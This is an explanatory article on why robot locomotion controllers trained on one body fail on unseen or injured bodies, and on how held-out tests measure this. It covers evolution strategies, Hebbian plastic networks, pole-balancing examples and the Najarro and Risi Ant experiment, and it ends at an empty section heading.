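# Generalisation to unseen bodies in evolved and learned agents: overfitting to training morphologies and how to test for it

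## Controllers, bodies and what counts as out of distribution

A legged robot, real or simulated, has a body and a controller. The body, or morphology, is its physical make-up: limbs, joints, lengths, masses and motors. The controller, often called a policy in the literature, is the function that turns sensor readings into motor commands, usually a neural network. An optimiser sets the network's connection strengths by trying many settings in a physics simulator, scoring how well the body walks under each, and moving towards the settings that score better.

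Usually all of those trials take place on one body. The resulting controller may walk well on that body but fall over when a leg is shorter, a joint jams, or a physical robot replaces the simulated one. This is a form of overfitting in which the controller has come to depend on features of its training body that other bodies do not share. *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations* (Triebold and Yaman, 2024) points out that retraining after damage in the field may require too many resources or be impossible.

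Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, were slow to measure the problem. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), many of them tested policies in the same environment used for training, while researchers in supervised learning routinely kept training and test data separate.

### The control loop

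Many of the experiments use the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with two motorised joints on each leg. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used a version that runs in the Bullet physics engine. At each time step, the simulator gives the network 28 numbers describing the robot's position and velocity. The network returns eight numbers, which set the torque (turning force) of the motor at each joint. The simulator then calculates how the body moves and produces 28 new readings. A full trial lasts 1,000 time steps.

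Each artificial neuron in the network multiplies each input by a connection weight, adds up the products and squashes the sum into the range from -1 to 1. Najarro and Risi's network has 28 inputs and layers of 128, 64 and 8 neurons, which gives 28 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 8 = 12,288 weights.

Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation page for the MuJoCo simulator's version of Ant, lists 27 basic readings: the height of the torso, four numbers for its orientation, eight joint angles, six torso velocities and eight joint velocities. The latest release adds 78 contact-force readings by default. The list does not include leg length or mass, so a controller with these inputs can detect a change of body only indirectly, from the different movements that the same torques produce.

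A raw Ant score also means little without the version and reward that produced it. Najarro and Risi scored the robot by the distance it covered along a fixed axis. The MuJoCo version rewards forward speed, subtracts penalties for large torques and hard contacts, and by default adds one point for each step the robot stays "healthy", which mostly means keeping its torso at a reasonable height. Triebold and Yaman set that bonus to zero because a controller could otherwise earn it by standing still.

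### Scores, held-out bodies and the generalisation gap

J(c, m) is the average score of controller c on body m over repeated trials, since each trial starts from a slightly different random pose. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar symbol for the expected sum of rewards that a policy collects in a given environment. The body stays the same throughout a trial and may change only between trials, which is also how Kirk and colleagues define the "context" of an environment. This notation therefore doesn't cover changes during a trial, such as a leg breaking halfway through a walk.

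For a set of bodies M, the score is the mean over its members:

J(c, M) = (1/|M|) · Σ J(c, m), summed over every m in M.

The training set, M_train, contains the bodies on which the optimiser scores controllers. The held-out set, M_test, contains bodies that play no part in optimising a controller or in choosing between finished ones. The generalisation gap is the difference:

gap(c) = J(c, M_train) − J(c, M_test).

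A controller that averages 1,000 units of distance on its training bodies and 400 on the held-out ones has a generalisation gap of 600. The gap can mislead on its own, because a controller that collapses on every body has a gap of zero, and a mediocre one might too if the held-out bodies happen to be easier to move. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the held-out score, never instead of it.

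### Inside and outside the training range

An out-of-distribution (OOD) body lies outside the range or kind of bodies that training drew from. A held-out body can still be in distribution. Suppose a program generates 1,000 Ants with random leg lengths and a researcher trains a controller on 900 of them. The other 100 are new to the controller but come from the same distribution, so good scores on them show only that it has not memorised the 900 training bodies.

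When bodies are described by numbers, the training range is easy to state. Suppose the training bodies have upper legs between 0.2 and 0.5 units long and lower legs between 0.4 and 0.7. Testing on a new body with lengths 0.33 and 0.58 is interpolation, and testing on one with an upper leg of 0.8 is extrapolation. Packer and colleagues built their benchmark on this distinction. Each of their six simulated tasks has default settings, settings drawn at random from a box around the defaults, and extreme settings drawn from intervals on either side of that box. Ordinary algorithms trained on varied settings interpolated fairly well, but extrapolation was harder.

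An unseen combination falls between these two cases. If every long-legged training body also had a heavy torso, a long-legged body with a light torso could have every measurement within the training range, but the controller would not have been trained on a body like it. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. A real robot can fit more than one case. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes tests on the Unitree B2, a four-legged robot that is larger, heavier and stronger than most of the training robots. Its mass and torque were slightly outside the training range and other measurements were within it, but no training robot had the same combination of inertia, stance and motor strength.

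The idea of interpolation applies less well to damaged bodies, because injuries to the left and right front legs, for example, do not lie on a scale. Such bodies are better described by listing which injuries occurred in training and which did not.

Papers also differ in what they call out of distribution. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, count both interpolation and extrapolation as out-of-distribution generalisation, so "OOD" in a paper's title is weak evidence that the test bodies were far from the training bodies.

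Robustness is a related but narrower idea. A controller c is robust around body m if small changes to the body reduce its performance only slightly. Formally, for some small distance δ and tolerable loss ε, J(c, m′) ≥ J(c, m) − ε for every body m′ within δ of m. This definition applies to bodies what Triebold and Yaman call local robustness, which they define for a network's inputs. They reserve generalisability for performance that transfers to situations the controller has not encountered. A controller may perform almost as well with a leg 2 per cent shorter but fail completely when half the leg is gone. No agreed value of δ separates robustness from generalisability, so a claim of robustness needs to include the size of the change.

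### How an optimiser finds a controller

An evolution strategy (ES) treats the controller as a list of adjustable numbers, θ, and needs only a score from the simulator. Najarro and Risi's version works as follows.

1. Fill θ with random starting values.
2. Draw n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ from a normal distribution, and make n candidates by adding a little of each to θ. Candidate i is θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the variation.
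3. Run every candidate on the training bodies and record its score F, here the mean distance over those bodies.
4. Shift θ towards the variations that scored well:

θ_new = θ + (α / nσ) · Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

5. Return to step 2 with the new θ.

The learning rate α controls the size of the step. For example, if a single parameter has θ = 1, σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, two candidates with ε = +1 and ε = −1 have the values 1.1 and 0.9. If they score 12 and 8 respectively, θ increases by 0.01 / (2 × 0.1) × (12 − 8) = 0.2, to 1.2. For the Ant, Najarro and Risi used 500 candidates per generation, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, both shrinking slowly over time. A replication in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020) reached high rewards on the same robot in 500 generations.

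F is J(c, M_train) for the controller that θ defines. If M_train contains one body, no term in the formula favours a controller that would also work on another. However, the method makes it easy to select for breadth. Pedersen (2023) notes in *Bio-Inspired Approaches to Adaptive Artificial Agents* that a researcher can test each candidate in several different trials and combine the results into one score.

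A gradient method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the results of individual actions within each trial to calculate, with calculus, how to change each weight so that actions with better-than-expected results become more probable. To keep an update from going too far, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced an objective that clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, removing the incentive to push the ratio past a set limit.

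### Static, recurrent and plastic networks

The weights of a static network do not change after training. If the network is also feedforward, meaning that signals run only from input to output, the same sensor readings always produce the same commands, whatever happened earlier.

A recurrent network also has fixed weights, but it carries a memory by feeding some of its own activity back in at the next time step. A common type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which uses adjustable gates to control how much of the old memory stays and how much new input enters. If two bodies produce identical readings at one instant but produced different readings over the previous second, a recurrent network can respond to that difference.

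In a plastic network the weights themselves keep changing while the robot moves. The usual inspiration is Hebbian learning, the idea from neuroscience that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. A widely used general form, as *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) notes, is the ABCD rule:

change in w = η(A·o_i·o_j + B·o_i + C·o_j + D)

Here w is the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, o_i and o_j are the activities of the two neurons, and η is a learning rate. A scales the effect of joint activity, B that of the sending neuron alone and C that of the receiving neuron alone, while D is a constant drift. With η = 0.5, A = 1, B = C = 0, D = −0.1 and activities of 0.8 and 0.5, the weight rises by 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1) = 0.15. If both neurons are silent, it falls by 0.05.

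The rule is local, using the activity of two neurons and no error signal from the task. Each of the 12,288 connections in Najarro and Risi's network has its own A, B, C, D and η, and the evolution strategy optimises only these 61,440 coefficients. The weights start every trial at random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and the rule updates them at each time step as sensor readings pass through the network. The evolution strategy uses reward to adjust the coefficients between trials, but the robot receives no reward while it walks.

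All three types of network can be tested zero-shot, that is, on a new body without further training. Kirk and colleagues allow a policy to adapt within a single trial as long as nothing carries over from earlier trials on the test body. The choice of network seems to matter. On an Ant with four training bodies and one unseen body, *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* found that static networks did best on average in training, while LSTM and Hebbian networks did better on the unseen body. The results varied enough to leave that ordering in some doubt.

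### Tolerating, adapting to and measuring a new body

The simplest way to cope with an unfamiliar body is to use a single behaviour that works tolerably on many bodies. Domain randomisation aims to produce such a behaviour by varying physical properties such as friction, mass or leg length in the simulator during training, so that the controller cannot rely on one setting. As Kirk and colleagues explain, the hope is that a wide enough range of simulated conditions will come close to the conditions of deployment. However, Packer and colleagues observe that a policy that must not fail on a few difficult variants may have to perform worse on many others.

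A controller can instead adapt while acting, using recurrent memory, plastic weights or a separate network that compresses recent movements into a short description of the current body. This ought to work better than a single behaviour that compromises across bodies, but it is harder to train. Packer and colleagues tested RL², a recurrent method meant to learn the dynamics of each new environment from experience. With the same training resources, it never performed as well as ordinary algorithms trained on varied settings. That result dates from 2018 and is as much evidence about the difficulty of training RL² as about adaptation in general.

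The remaining option is to supply the body's dimensions as extra inputs. Ndir and colleagues expected this to set the upper bound when they compared all three approaches on four simulated tasks. When a car with varying engine power had to climb a hill, supplying the power as an input beat every alternative during training. On an Ant with a varying torso mass, supplying the mass came last. The area under the training curve, averaged over ten runs, was 57,552 for a single fixed policy, 62,282 for a policy that learned to infer the change from recent movements, and −20,673 for the policy that received the true mass. That policy also did substantially worse than the inferring policies on held-out masses. Because it had already done badly in training, this looks more like a failure to learn than a failure to generalise, and the runs were short, at 30,000 steps.

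More recent work suggests that generalisation depends heavily on how the controller uses the measurements. In the tests that included the B2, *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* compared two systems that received identical descriptions of each robot. One was a PPO policy with the description added to its inputs. The other, called QWM, first learned a model that predicts how a robot with a given description will move, then trained its policy inside that model. The researchers trained both systems on seven robots and tested them on an eighth, with a specialist trained on that robot for reference. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, before a trial ended.

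| Held-out robot | Position relative to training range | PPO with description | QWM | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D | inside | 530 | 949 | 981 |
| Unitree Go1 | inside | 602 | 974 | 996 |
| Unitree B2 | partly outside | 337 | 925 | 961 |

The two systems had performed equally well on the training robots, so the difference is in generalisation. Its cause is less certain. The paper attributes it to the learned model of movement, but QWM also has a memory of recent readings that can correct a wrong description, which the PPO policy lacks. When the researchers corrupted the description by 20 per cent, QWM kept about 80 per cent of its trial length and the PPO policy kept about a third. QWM is better understood as both measuring the body and adapting to it.

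*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) deliberately combines a description of the body with memory. Its single policy reads each robot's engineering description file and has a recurrent encoder. The policy controlled simulated robots with two, three and four legs, including variants absent from training. For an injured robot, the memory may matter more than the file, which still describes the body before the injury.

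## Why a controller fitted to one body fails on another

A training score measures how well a controller performed on its training bodies, but not how close it came to failing. Two controllers with the same score can therefore behave very differently on a body with a longer or heavier limb. The reasons are easiest to see on a body simple enough to solve by hand.

### Balancing a pole

A light rod of length l stands on a hinge, with a mass m at its top. Its tilt from the vertical is θ and its rate of tilting is θ′. Gravity pulls it further over with a torque of mgl sin θ, which is nearly mglθ when the tilt is small. A motor at the hinge pushes back with a torque of kθ + dθ′, where k sets how strongly the motor responds to tilt and d how strongly it damps movement. For small tilts, the motion obeys

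ml²θ″ + dθ′ + (k − mgl)θ = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring with stiffness k − mgl. When d is positive, the pole returns to upright if k is greater than mgl and tips away if k is smaller.

A 0.5 m pole with a mass of 1 kg needs k above 4.9, taking g = 9.8. Controllers with k = 6 and k = 12 both balance it, so they get the same score if the score counts only time spent upright. But the k = 6 controller fails on any pole of that mass longer than 6/9.8 = 0.61 m, while the k = 12 controller works up to 1.22 m.

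A penalty on effort, common in locomotion rewards, can favour the weaker controller. If d = 0.5 and the 0.5 m pole starts at rest with a tilt of 0.1 radians, the squared torque integrated over time is 0.14 for k = 6 and 0.37 for k = 12. With heavier damping (d = 2), the order reverses because the weaker controller takes so long to right the pole. Performance on longer poles does not affect the score in either case.

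Adding a 0.7 m pole to the training set requires k to be above 6.86, which rules out the weaker controller. But a controller with k = 7 would still get a perfect training score and fail on poles slightly longer than 0.71 m. Extra training bodies move the point of failure, but it may still be only slightly beyond the longest pole in the training set.

Short poles impose the opposite limit. A digital controller updates its command every h seconds and holds it in between. Ignoring the other forces, one step of damping changes the pole's speed from θ′ to (1 − hd/ml²)θ′. If d is greater than 2ml²/h, the speed reverses and grows at every step. With h = 0.02 seconds, the limit on d is 25 for a 0.5 m pole but only 1 for a 0.1 m pole. A controller with k = 12 and d = 3 suits a 1 m pole but fails on poles shorter than about 0.17 m.

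If the range of poles is wide enough, no single pair of gains works for all of them. Suppose the controller must also shrink any tilt by a factor of about 2.7 every second. Then d must be at least 2ml² for the longest pole, but below 2ml²/h for the shortest to keep it stable. Both conditions can hold only if the longest pole is less than √(1/0.02), or about seven, times the length of the shortest. This is one source of the trade-off between specialists and generalists that Triebold and Yaman measured on simulated walkers. A controller that could detect the pole's length could avoid this trade-off by changing its gains.

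### Training for a safety margin

Some training methods try to make controllers tolerate more variation. Packer and colleagues tested one of these, EPOpt, which updates a policy using only its worst-scoring trials. After an initial period, they used the worst 10 per cent. With PPO and a feedforward network, EPOpt raised average success over six tasks from 71 to 85 per cent inside the training range and from 48 to 59 per cent in the extrapolation tests. With A2C, another gradient method, it usually failed to learn even the fixed version of a task.

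*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead evolves the reward function. An agent trains in a few fixed environments, and the method adjusts the reward according to the agent's scores in separate validation environments, so the validation environments can't also serve as a held-out test.

Limiting how much information a policy takes from its sensors can also help it generalise. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. The restricted policy trained on poles 0.45 to 0.55 units long and earned near-maximum scores on poles of 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8 units, with push forces also far above the training range. Generalisation collapsed when the restriction was too tight.

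CartPole is an easier test, though. If the pole is light compared with the cart, the cart's acceleration per radian of tilt has to exceed g, whatever the pole's length. A leg's joints have to supply the torque, so k must exceed mgl, which rises with length. Success on very long poles in CartPole is therefore weak evidence about legs.

### One sensor reading, several right answers

Righting a 0.5 m pole that is at rest with a tilt of 0.1 radians takes a torque above 0.49 newton-metres, while a 1 m pole in the same position needs more than 0.98. A torque of 0.7 therefore rights the short pole but lets the long one fall, and a feedforward controller that receives only tilt and speed can't distinguish the two. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) describes the general problem that different conditions can produce identical observations, so a purely reactive policy can't anticipate how a new environment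 will behave.

How much this matters depends on whether one command can serve every body. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, proved a version of this for agents that must reach a target whose position they can't see. A single path does well on average if the possible targets overlap, but it can do arbitrarily badly if progress towards one target means moving away from another. The two poles are an overlapping case, because a torque of 1.2 newton-metres rights both.

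In a system used by Beukman and colleagues, a quantity x changes at a rate of c times the command, and the policy is rewarded for keeping x near zero. A command that corrects x when c is positive makes it worse when c is negative. After training on c = −5, −1, 1 and 5, a policy that did not receive c generalised poorly over the range from −10 to 10, while policies that received c did much better. A motor wired backwards resembles a change in the sign of c, whereas a slightly shorter leg probably resembles the case where targets overlap.

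Giving a controller measurements of its body can also cause overfitting, because the network may come to depend on inputs that never varied in training. In a CartPole experiment, Beukman and colleagues added irrelevant inputs to the body description that were always 1 in training and 0 in testing. A standard policy, which received the description alongside its sensor readings, performed much worse with 20 of these inputs. A policy that used a second network to turn the description into some of the controller's weights still performed well with 100. The pattern was similar for an Ant trained with three masses and tested on 200.

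### Errors that feed back through the loop

Small errors matter more when each movement affects the next reading. On a 0.7 m pole, the controller with k = 6 and d = 0.5 supplies about 87 per cent of the torque needed to cancel gravity, so an initial tilt of one degree grows to about ten degrees in three seconds. A neural network controller trained only on the short pole might never have encountered a tilt that large in training, and its response there could be arbitrary.

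Experiments with sensor noise offer indirect evidence that persistent errors do more harm than a single disturbance. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box. With 100 training starts, the arm scored about −50 on new starts (closer to zero is better). Multiplying the starting position and speed by 100 reduced the score only to −59. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.2 to every sensor reading reduced it to −94, almost as bad as the score of a noise-free arm trained from a single start. The two disturbances aren't on a common scale, so the comparison is only suggestive. A changed body also causes errors at every step, but these tend to push in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel.

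### Dependence on exact details

An optimiser keeps whatever raises the score, including reliance on coincidences. For example, *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports that Brute, an algorithm that ignores the screen and searches for a good fixed sequence of button presses, beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Small disturbances ruin such a sequence. A gait that depends on a foot touching the ground at an exact moment would fail for the same reason if the leg were slightly shorter.

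Adding randomness to training makes exact timing less useful, but agents can still memorise in other ways. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to collect objects in mazes, varying the starting position and making the simulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. The agents still memorised their training mazes, even when the researchers had assigned the objects' values at random. Adding the randomness only at test time did not expose the problem either, because agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly on the old ones. Similarly, a controller that copes with random starts and noisy motors on one body may still depend on that body's proportions.

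Differences in mass and other dynamic properties can make a policy less reliable on some robot arms. In *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026), a baseline policy trained by imitation succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time on five training robots and 81.8 per cent on four unseen ones. Despite these similar averages, it did worse on robots with unusual dynamics. It succeeded only 60 per cent of the time on one of these, the UR10e, which the paper attributes to overfitting to lightweight robots.

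### How limited training hides part of the task

A controller could receive all the relevant information about a new body without having learned how to use it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this turns a fully observed task into a partially observed one. In a fully observed task, or Markov decision process (MDP), the current observation contains everything an agent needs to choose the best action, so memory doesn't help. In a partially observed task (POMDP), something relevant is hidden, and the best policy generally needs memory.

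Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can follow a map, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. Training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly. A new zoo's map also shows where the otters are, but if the robot misreads it, that information is in effect hidden from the robot. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, looking through the windows would have been the better policy.

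The formal version starts from the training data D. Many environments M are consistent with D, each with some probability P(M | D). The *epistemic POMDP* (epistemic because the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge) draws one of these environments at the start of each trial and does not reveal which. The expected score of a policy π is then

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π), summed over every possible M,

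where J_M(π) is its score in environment M. If the probabilities are right, this equals the expected score in the unseen test conditions. Ordinary training instead finds the best policy for a single environment, the one that the training data define.

One of Ghosh and colleagues' proofs can be restated in terms of gaits. Suppose a robot is equally likely to have either of two bodies. Gait A scores 1 on the first body and −2 on the second, gait B does the reverse, and a slow shuffle scores 0 on both. The shuffle isn't the best gait for either body, but a robot that can't detect which body it has should use it, because A and B each average −0.5. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in 99 per cent of possible environments and still do worse on average than random actions, if it fails badly enough in the remaining 1 per cent.

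Ghosh and colleagues also tested the idea on pictures of clothing. An agent had up to 20 attempts to name each item and lost a point for every wrong answer. After training on 10,000 pictures, a standard algorithm repeated the same wrong answer on unfamiliar ones until the trial ended. A version that ruled out each failed answer did equally well in training and better on new pictures. A controller with no memory could get stuck in the same way, repeating a step that an injured leg can't complete.

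LEEP, a method for harder tasks, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy. On four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, a decline that LEEP avoided. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so averaging alone does not explain LEEP's gain. None of these experiments varied a robot's body, although the mathematics covers that case.

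This uncertainty differs from an unmeasured leg length, which stays hidden from the controller no matter how many bodies it trains on. Adding the length as an input solves that problem but does not train the controller to handle lengths absent from the training bodies. This may partly explain why the PPO policy did badly on the Unitree B2 despite receiving an accurate description of the robot.

Memory alone may not be enough either. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) distinguishes the epistemic POMDP from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt across a specified range of tasks. A recurrent controller trained on 100 bodies can learn to identify which sort of body it has, but its training includes no uncertainty about sorts of bodies outside those 100.

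### Evidence of overfitting since 2018

In 2018 several groups measured overfitting by separating training and test conditions. The clearest results come from the maze study by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues. Every type of agent in the table below reached the maximum reward of 2.1 on its training mazes. The table shows rewards on new mazes, averaged over the top three agents of each type.

| Training mazes | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Larger convolutional network |
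|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The number of training conditions needed varies widely between tasks. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that about five training starts were enough for the throwing arm, but when they added four decoy boxes, 100 starts still left a gap between training and test performance. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a sizeable gap even after training on 20,000 mazes, in a game where agents saw only their immediate surroundings.

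Packer and colleagues used PPO to train a one-legged hopper to travel 20 metres. It succeeded 86 per cent of the time with a fixed body, but only 40 per cent when power, density and friction varied in both training and testing. Its extrapolation score was 10 per cent. Because they chose the ranges by hand to make policies trained on the default settings struggle, these figures are evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is.

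Recent work trains on far more varied robots, but a gap in ability remains. *OmniAct* (2026) reports 63.0 per cent success on unseen simulated robots, 5.1 percentage points above the next best method. On the tasks that both attempted, OmniAct reached 64.7 per cent and the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra 41.1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra kept trying different solutions, much as an agent should under the epistemic POMDP. It was still 9.9 points behind with twice as many steps, so trying alternatives evidently isn't enough if each attempt is slow or poorly chosen.

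### Does bias and variance explain the trade-off?

Triebold and Yaman explain specialists and generalists through the bias-variance trade-off from statistics. In their account, a specialist has high variance and overfits, while a generalist has high bias and underfits. For a model that predicts numbers, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance + irreducible noise.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of models trained on many samples of data. Variance measures how much those predictions differ from one sample to the next.

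The pole example doesn't fit this account. If every training run on the 0.5 m pole ends with k = 6, the controllers have no variance, yet they all drop the 0.7 m pole. More data normally reduces variance, but more trials on the short pole would not help here. The failure is a systematic error caused by testing on a different body.

Variance is a better explanation when the training bodies are a random sample from a larger population. Controllers trained on different sets of ten bodies will differ, and more bodies should narrow the gap, as more mazes did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this error with two routes. One gives a reward of 0.6 every three steps and the other gives 1 every six steps on average, so the first is better. In a small sample, the second may happen to give its reward more often, and an agent that relies on the sample will choose it.

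Model size is also an unreliable guide to variance here. Triebold and Yaman used the same size of network for one training body as for 64, so their comparison changes the training task but not the model's flexibility. In the maze study, the larger convolutional networks could memorise random mazes at least as well as the fully connected ones, but they did better on new, regular mazes. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) likewise found that larger networks performed better despite overfitting, because the bias of small networks reduced performance more than overfitting did.

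The comparison with supervised learning is also limited because the standard formula scores each prediction separately, on inputs that do not depend on the model. A walking controller's commands affect its later sensor readings, so an error can lead to unfamiliar inputs and then to larger errors. But because the controller acts over time, it may also be able to detect a failed movement and try another, which a classifier with one attempt cannot do.

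A generalist may therefore perform worse on a single body because the bodies need incompatible commands, the network is too small, or the optimiser had too little time for each body. Longer training and larger networks would help to separate these explanations. The loss is not inevitable. Triebold and Yaman's CartPole controllers kept the best possible median score on the default pole as the training range widened, and Packer and colleagues found that training on varied settings sometimes improved performance on the default one.

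## A four-legged robot with one injured leg held out of training

Urzelai and Floreano argued in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* (2001) that training with noise or in several environments works only if the designer can guess what will change later. They proposed plastic networks instead, arguing that a controller that has to build up its weights from scratch in every trial depends less on whatever happened to stay constant in training. They tested the idea on small wheeled robots. Two decades later, Najarro and Risi applied it to the simulated Ant and held one injured body out of training.

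### Small plastic controllers on wheeled robots

Urzelai and Floreano used the Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot, in a rectangular arena with a lamp at one end. The robot had to drive over a black patch at the other end to switch the lamp on, then reach a grey patch beneath the lamp and stay there. Its score was the fraction of a 50-second trial that it spent on the grey patch with the lamp lit. The robot had distance sensors, light sensors and a simple camera, but its controller received no information about the colour of the floor.

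The controller had 12 neurons, each connected to itself and to all the others, which gives 144 connections. For each neuron, an evolutionary algorithm chose a sign, a learning rate and one of four Hebbian rules, which applied to all of that neuron's incoming connections. All four rules strengthen a connection when both neurons are active. Three of them can also weaken it, for example when only one neuron is active. The weights started each trial at random values below 0.1 and changed every tenth of a second.

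For comparison, the same algorithm evolved fixed weights for the same network. A further control added fresh random noise to evolved weights at every step. After ten simulated runs of each kind, the best plastic controllers scored about 0.6 and the best fixed ones about 0.5. A person steering the robot by hand scored about 0.75. The noisy controllers did considerably worse than the plastic and fixed ones, so random variation in the weights doesn't explain the plastic controllers' lead.

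Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (2000), also let evolution choose between fixed and plastic connections for each neuron. The share of plastic neurons in the best controllers rose over the generations, which is evidence that plasticity helped with the training task but not direct evidence that it helps in new conditions.

Urzelai and Floreano tested those separately. They took the best controller from each run and made four changes, with no further evolution:

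- They darkened the walls, which then reflected less infrared light, so that the robot detected them later. The plastic controllers still completed the task, but none of the fixed ones did.
- They moved the controllers from the simulator to a physical Khepera. The fixed controllers lost more of their score, often because the robot got stuck against a wall or failed to approach the light.
- They moved the controllers to the Koala, a robot 32 cm square with six wheels and longer-range distance sensors. The plastic controllers lost a little and the fixed ones significantly more.
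- They put the light switch and the lamp in new places. The plastic controllers lost about 25 per cent of their score and the fixed ones about 65 per cent.

Only the Koala is a clear change of body. In one example, a plastic controller averaged 0.32 on it over three trials, while a fixed controller averaged 0.07. An earlier fixed-weight controller, evolved for simple navigation, had needed 20 more generations to adapt to the same change of robot. But switching to the Koala is a milder test than changing a legged robot's leg. Both wheeled robots steer by setting a left and a right wheel speed, so a command has roughly the same effect on each, whereas a change to a leg can alter the effect of every joint command.

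The fixed controllers may also have been fragile partly because evolution had optimised them less well. Their genetic code was 720 bits long, against 60 for the plastic controllers, and many of them drove in loops that worked only in the original arena. The comparison was still fair in that both kinds of network were recurrent, so the fixed controllers had a memory too, which matters for later experiments. The plastic controllers failed the task completely without their weight changes.

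### A separate rule for every connection

Najarro and Risi described this earlier work as limited to four types of rule, a small network and a simple navigation task. Their method gives each of the Ant network's 12,288 connections its own ABCD rule with five evolved coefficients. Every trial starts with random weights, which these rules must turn into working ones.

The network receives no reward signal and no label for the body, so it can respond to an injury only through its sensors. Changed joint readings alter the activity of the neurons, and the rules then change the weights differently. Najarro and Risi concluded that these patterns of activity were enough for the network to reach working weights on each body.

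The static comparison network has the same layers, but the evolution strategy optimises its weights directly. Both networks trained on the intact Ant and on an Ant with partial damage to its right front leg, and their fitness was the mean distance walked across these two bodies. The held-out body was an Ant with the same damage to its left front leg. The table gives average distances over 100 trials.

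| Body | Role | Plastic network | Static network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | training | 1,205 ± 100 | 1,604 ± 171 |
| Right front leg damaged | training | 1,132 ± 60 | 1,431 ± 54 |
| Left front leg damaged | held out | 471 ± 87 | 68 ± 56 |

On the training bodies, the robot walked about 30 per cent further with the static network than with the plastic one. On the held-out body, it walked about seven times as far with the plastic network. That was 42 per cent of its distance with the right leg damaged, compared with 5 per cent for the static network. Another version of the paper gives averages of 1,051, 1,019 and 452 for the plastic network and unchanged averages for the static one, but the pattern is the same.

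Najarro and Risi suggest two reasons for the plastic network's lower training scores. It may lose time at the start of each trial while its weights adjust, and the optimiser has five times as many parameters to tune. The random starting weights seem less likely to be the cause, because training on the Ant went about as well when the researchers evolved the starting weights along with the rules.

### How the held-out test came about

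In the first version of the paper, Najarro and Risi trained both networks on all three Ants and compared them on the same three, so no body was held out. The plastic network covered 1,278 units on the intact body, 440 with the right leg damaged and 860 with the left leg damaged. The static network covered 1,496, 2,158 and 41 units respectively.

A reviewer of Najarro and Risi's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected that these results could not support a claim of better generalisation, because the optimiser had already scored the controllers on every test body. The reviewer added that adaptation to unseen damage "would have been very convincing". Another reviewer was unimpressed by the distances, since the static network did far better on two of the three bodies.

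The second complaint is stronger when the scores are averaged. Over the three bodies, the static network averaged 1,232 and the plastic network 859. If the evolution strategy maximised that mean, as it did for the two training bodies in the final version, a controller that hardly moved on one body could still outscore one that walked on all three. The static network's 41 units may therefore reflect the scoring formula more than any inability to walk with a damaged left leg.

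The first reviewer also noticed that the two injured Ants are equivalent by symmetry. A static network should fail on the left-leg body in some runs and on the right-leg body in others, so it seemed odd that the network always failed on the same one. Najarro and Risi answered that their table described only the best solution, which happened to do better with one injury, and that which injury this was changed from run to run.

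They accepted the main objection and repeated the experiment with the left-leg body held out of training. To their surprise, the plastic network walked with all three bodies in each of three runs, while the static network walked with only the two it had trained on. They added these results to the final paper at the reviewer's request.

Najarro and Risi did not expect this result, which makes it more credible in one way. However, their choice of injuries was not neutral, because they picked bodies that they thought a network unable to adapt could not easily master. The held-out body came from that set.

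### A mirror image of a training body

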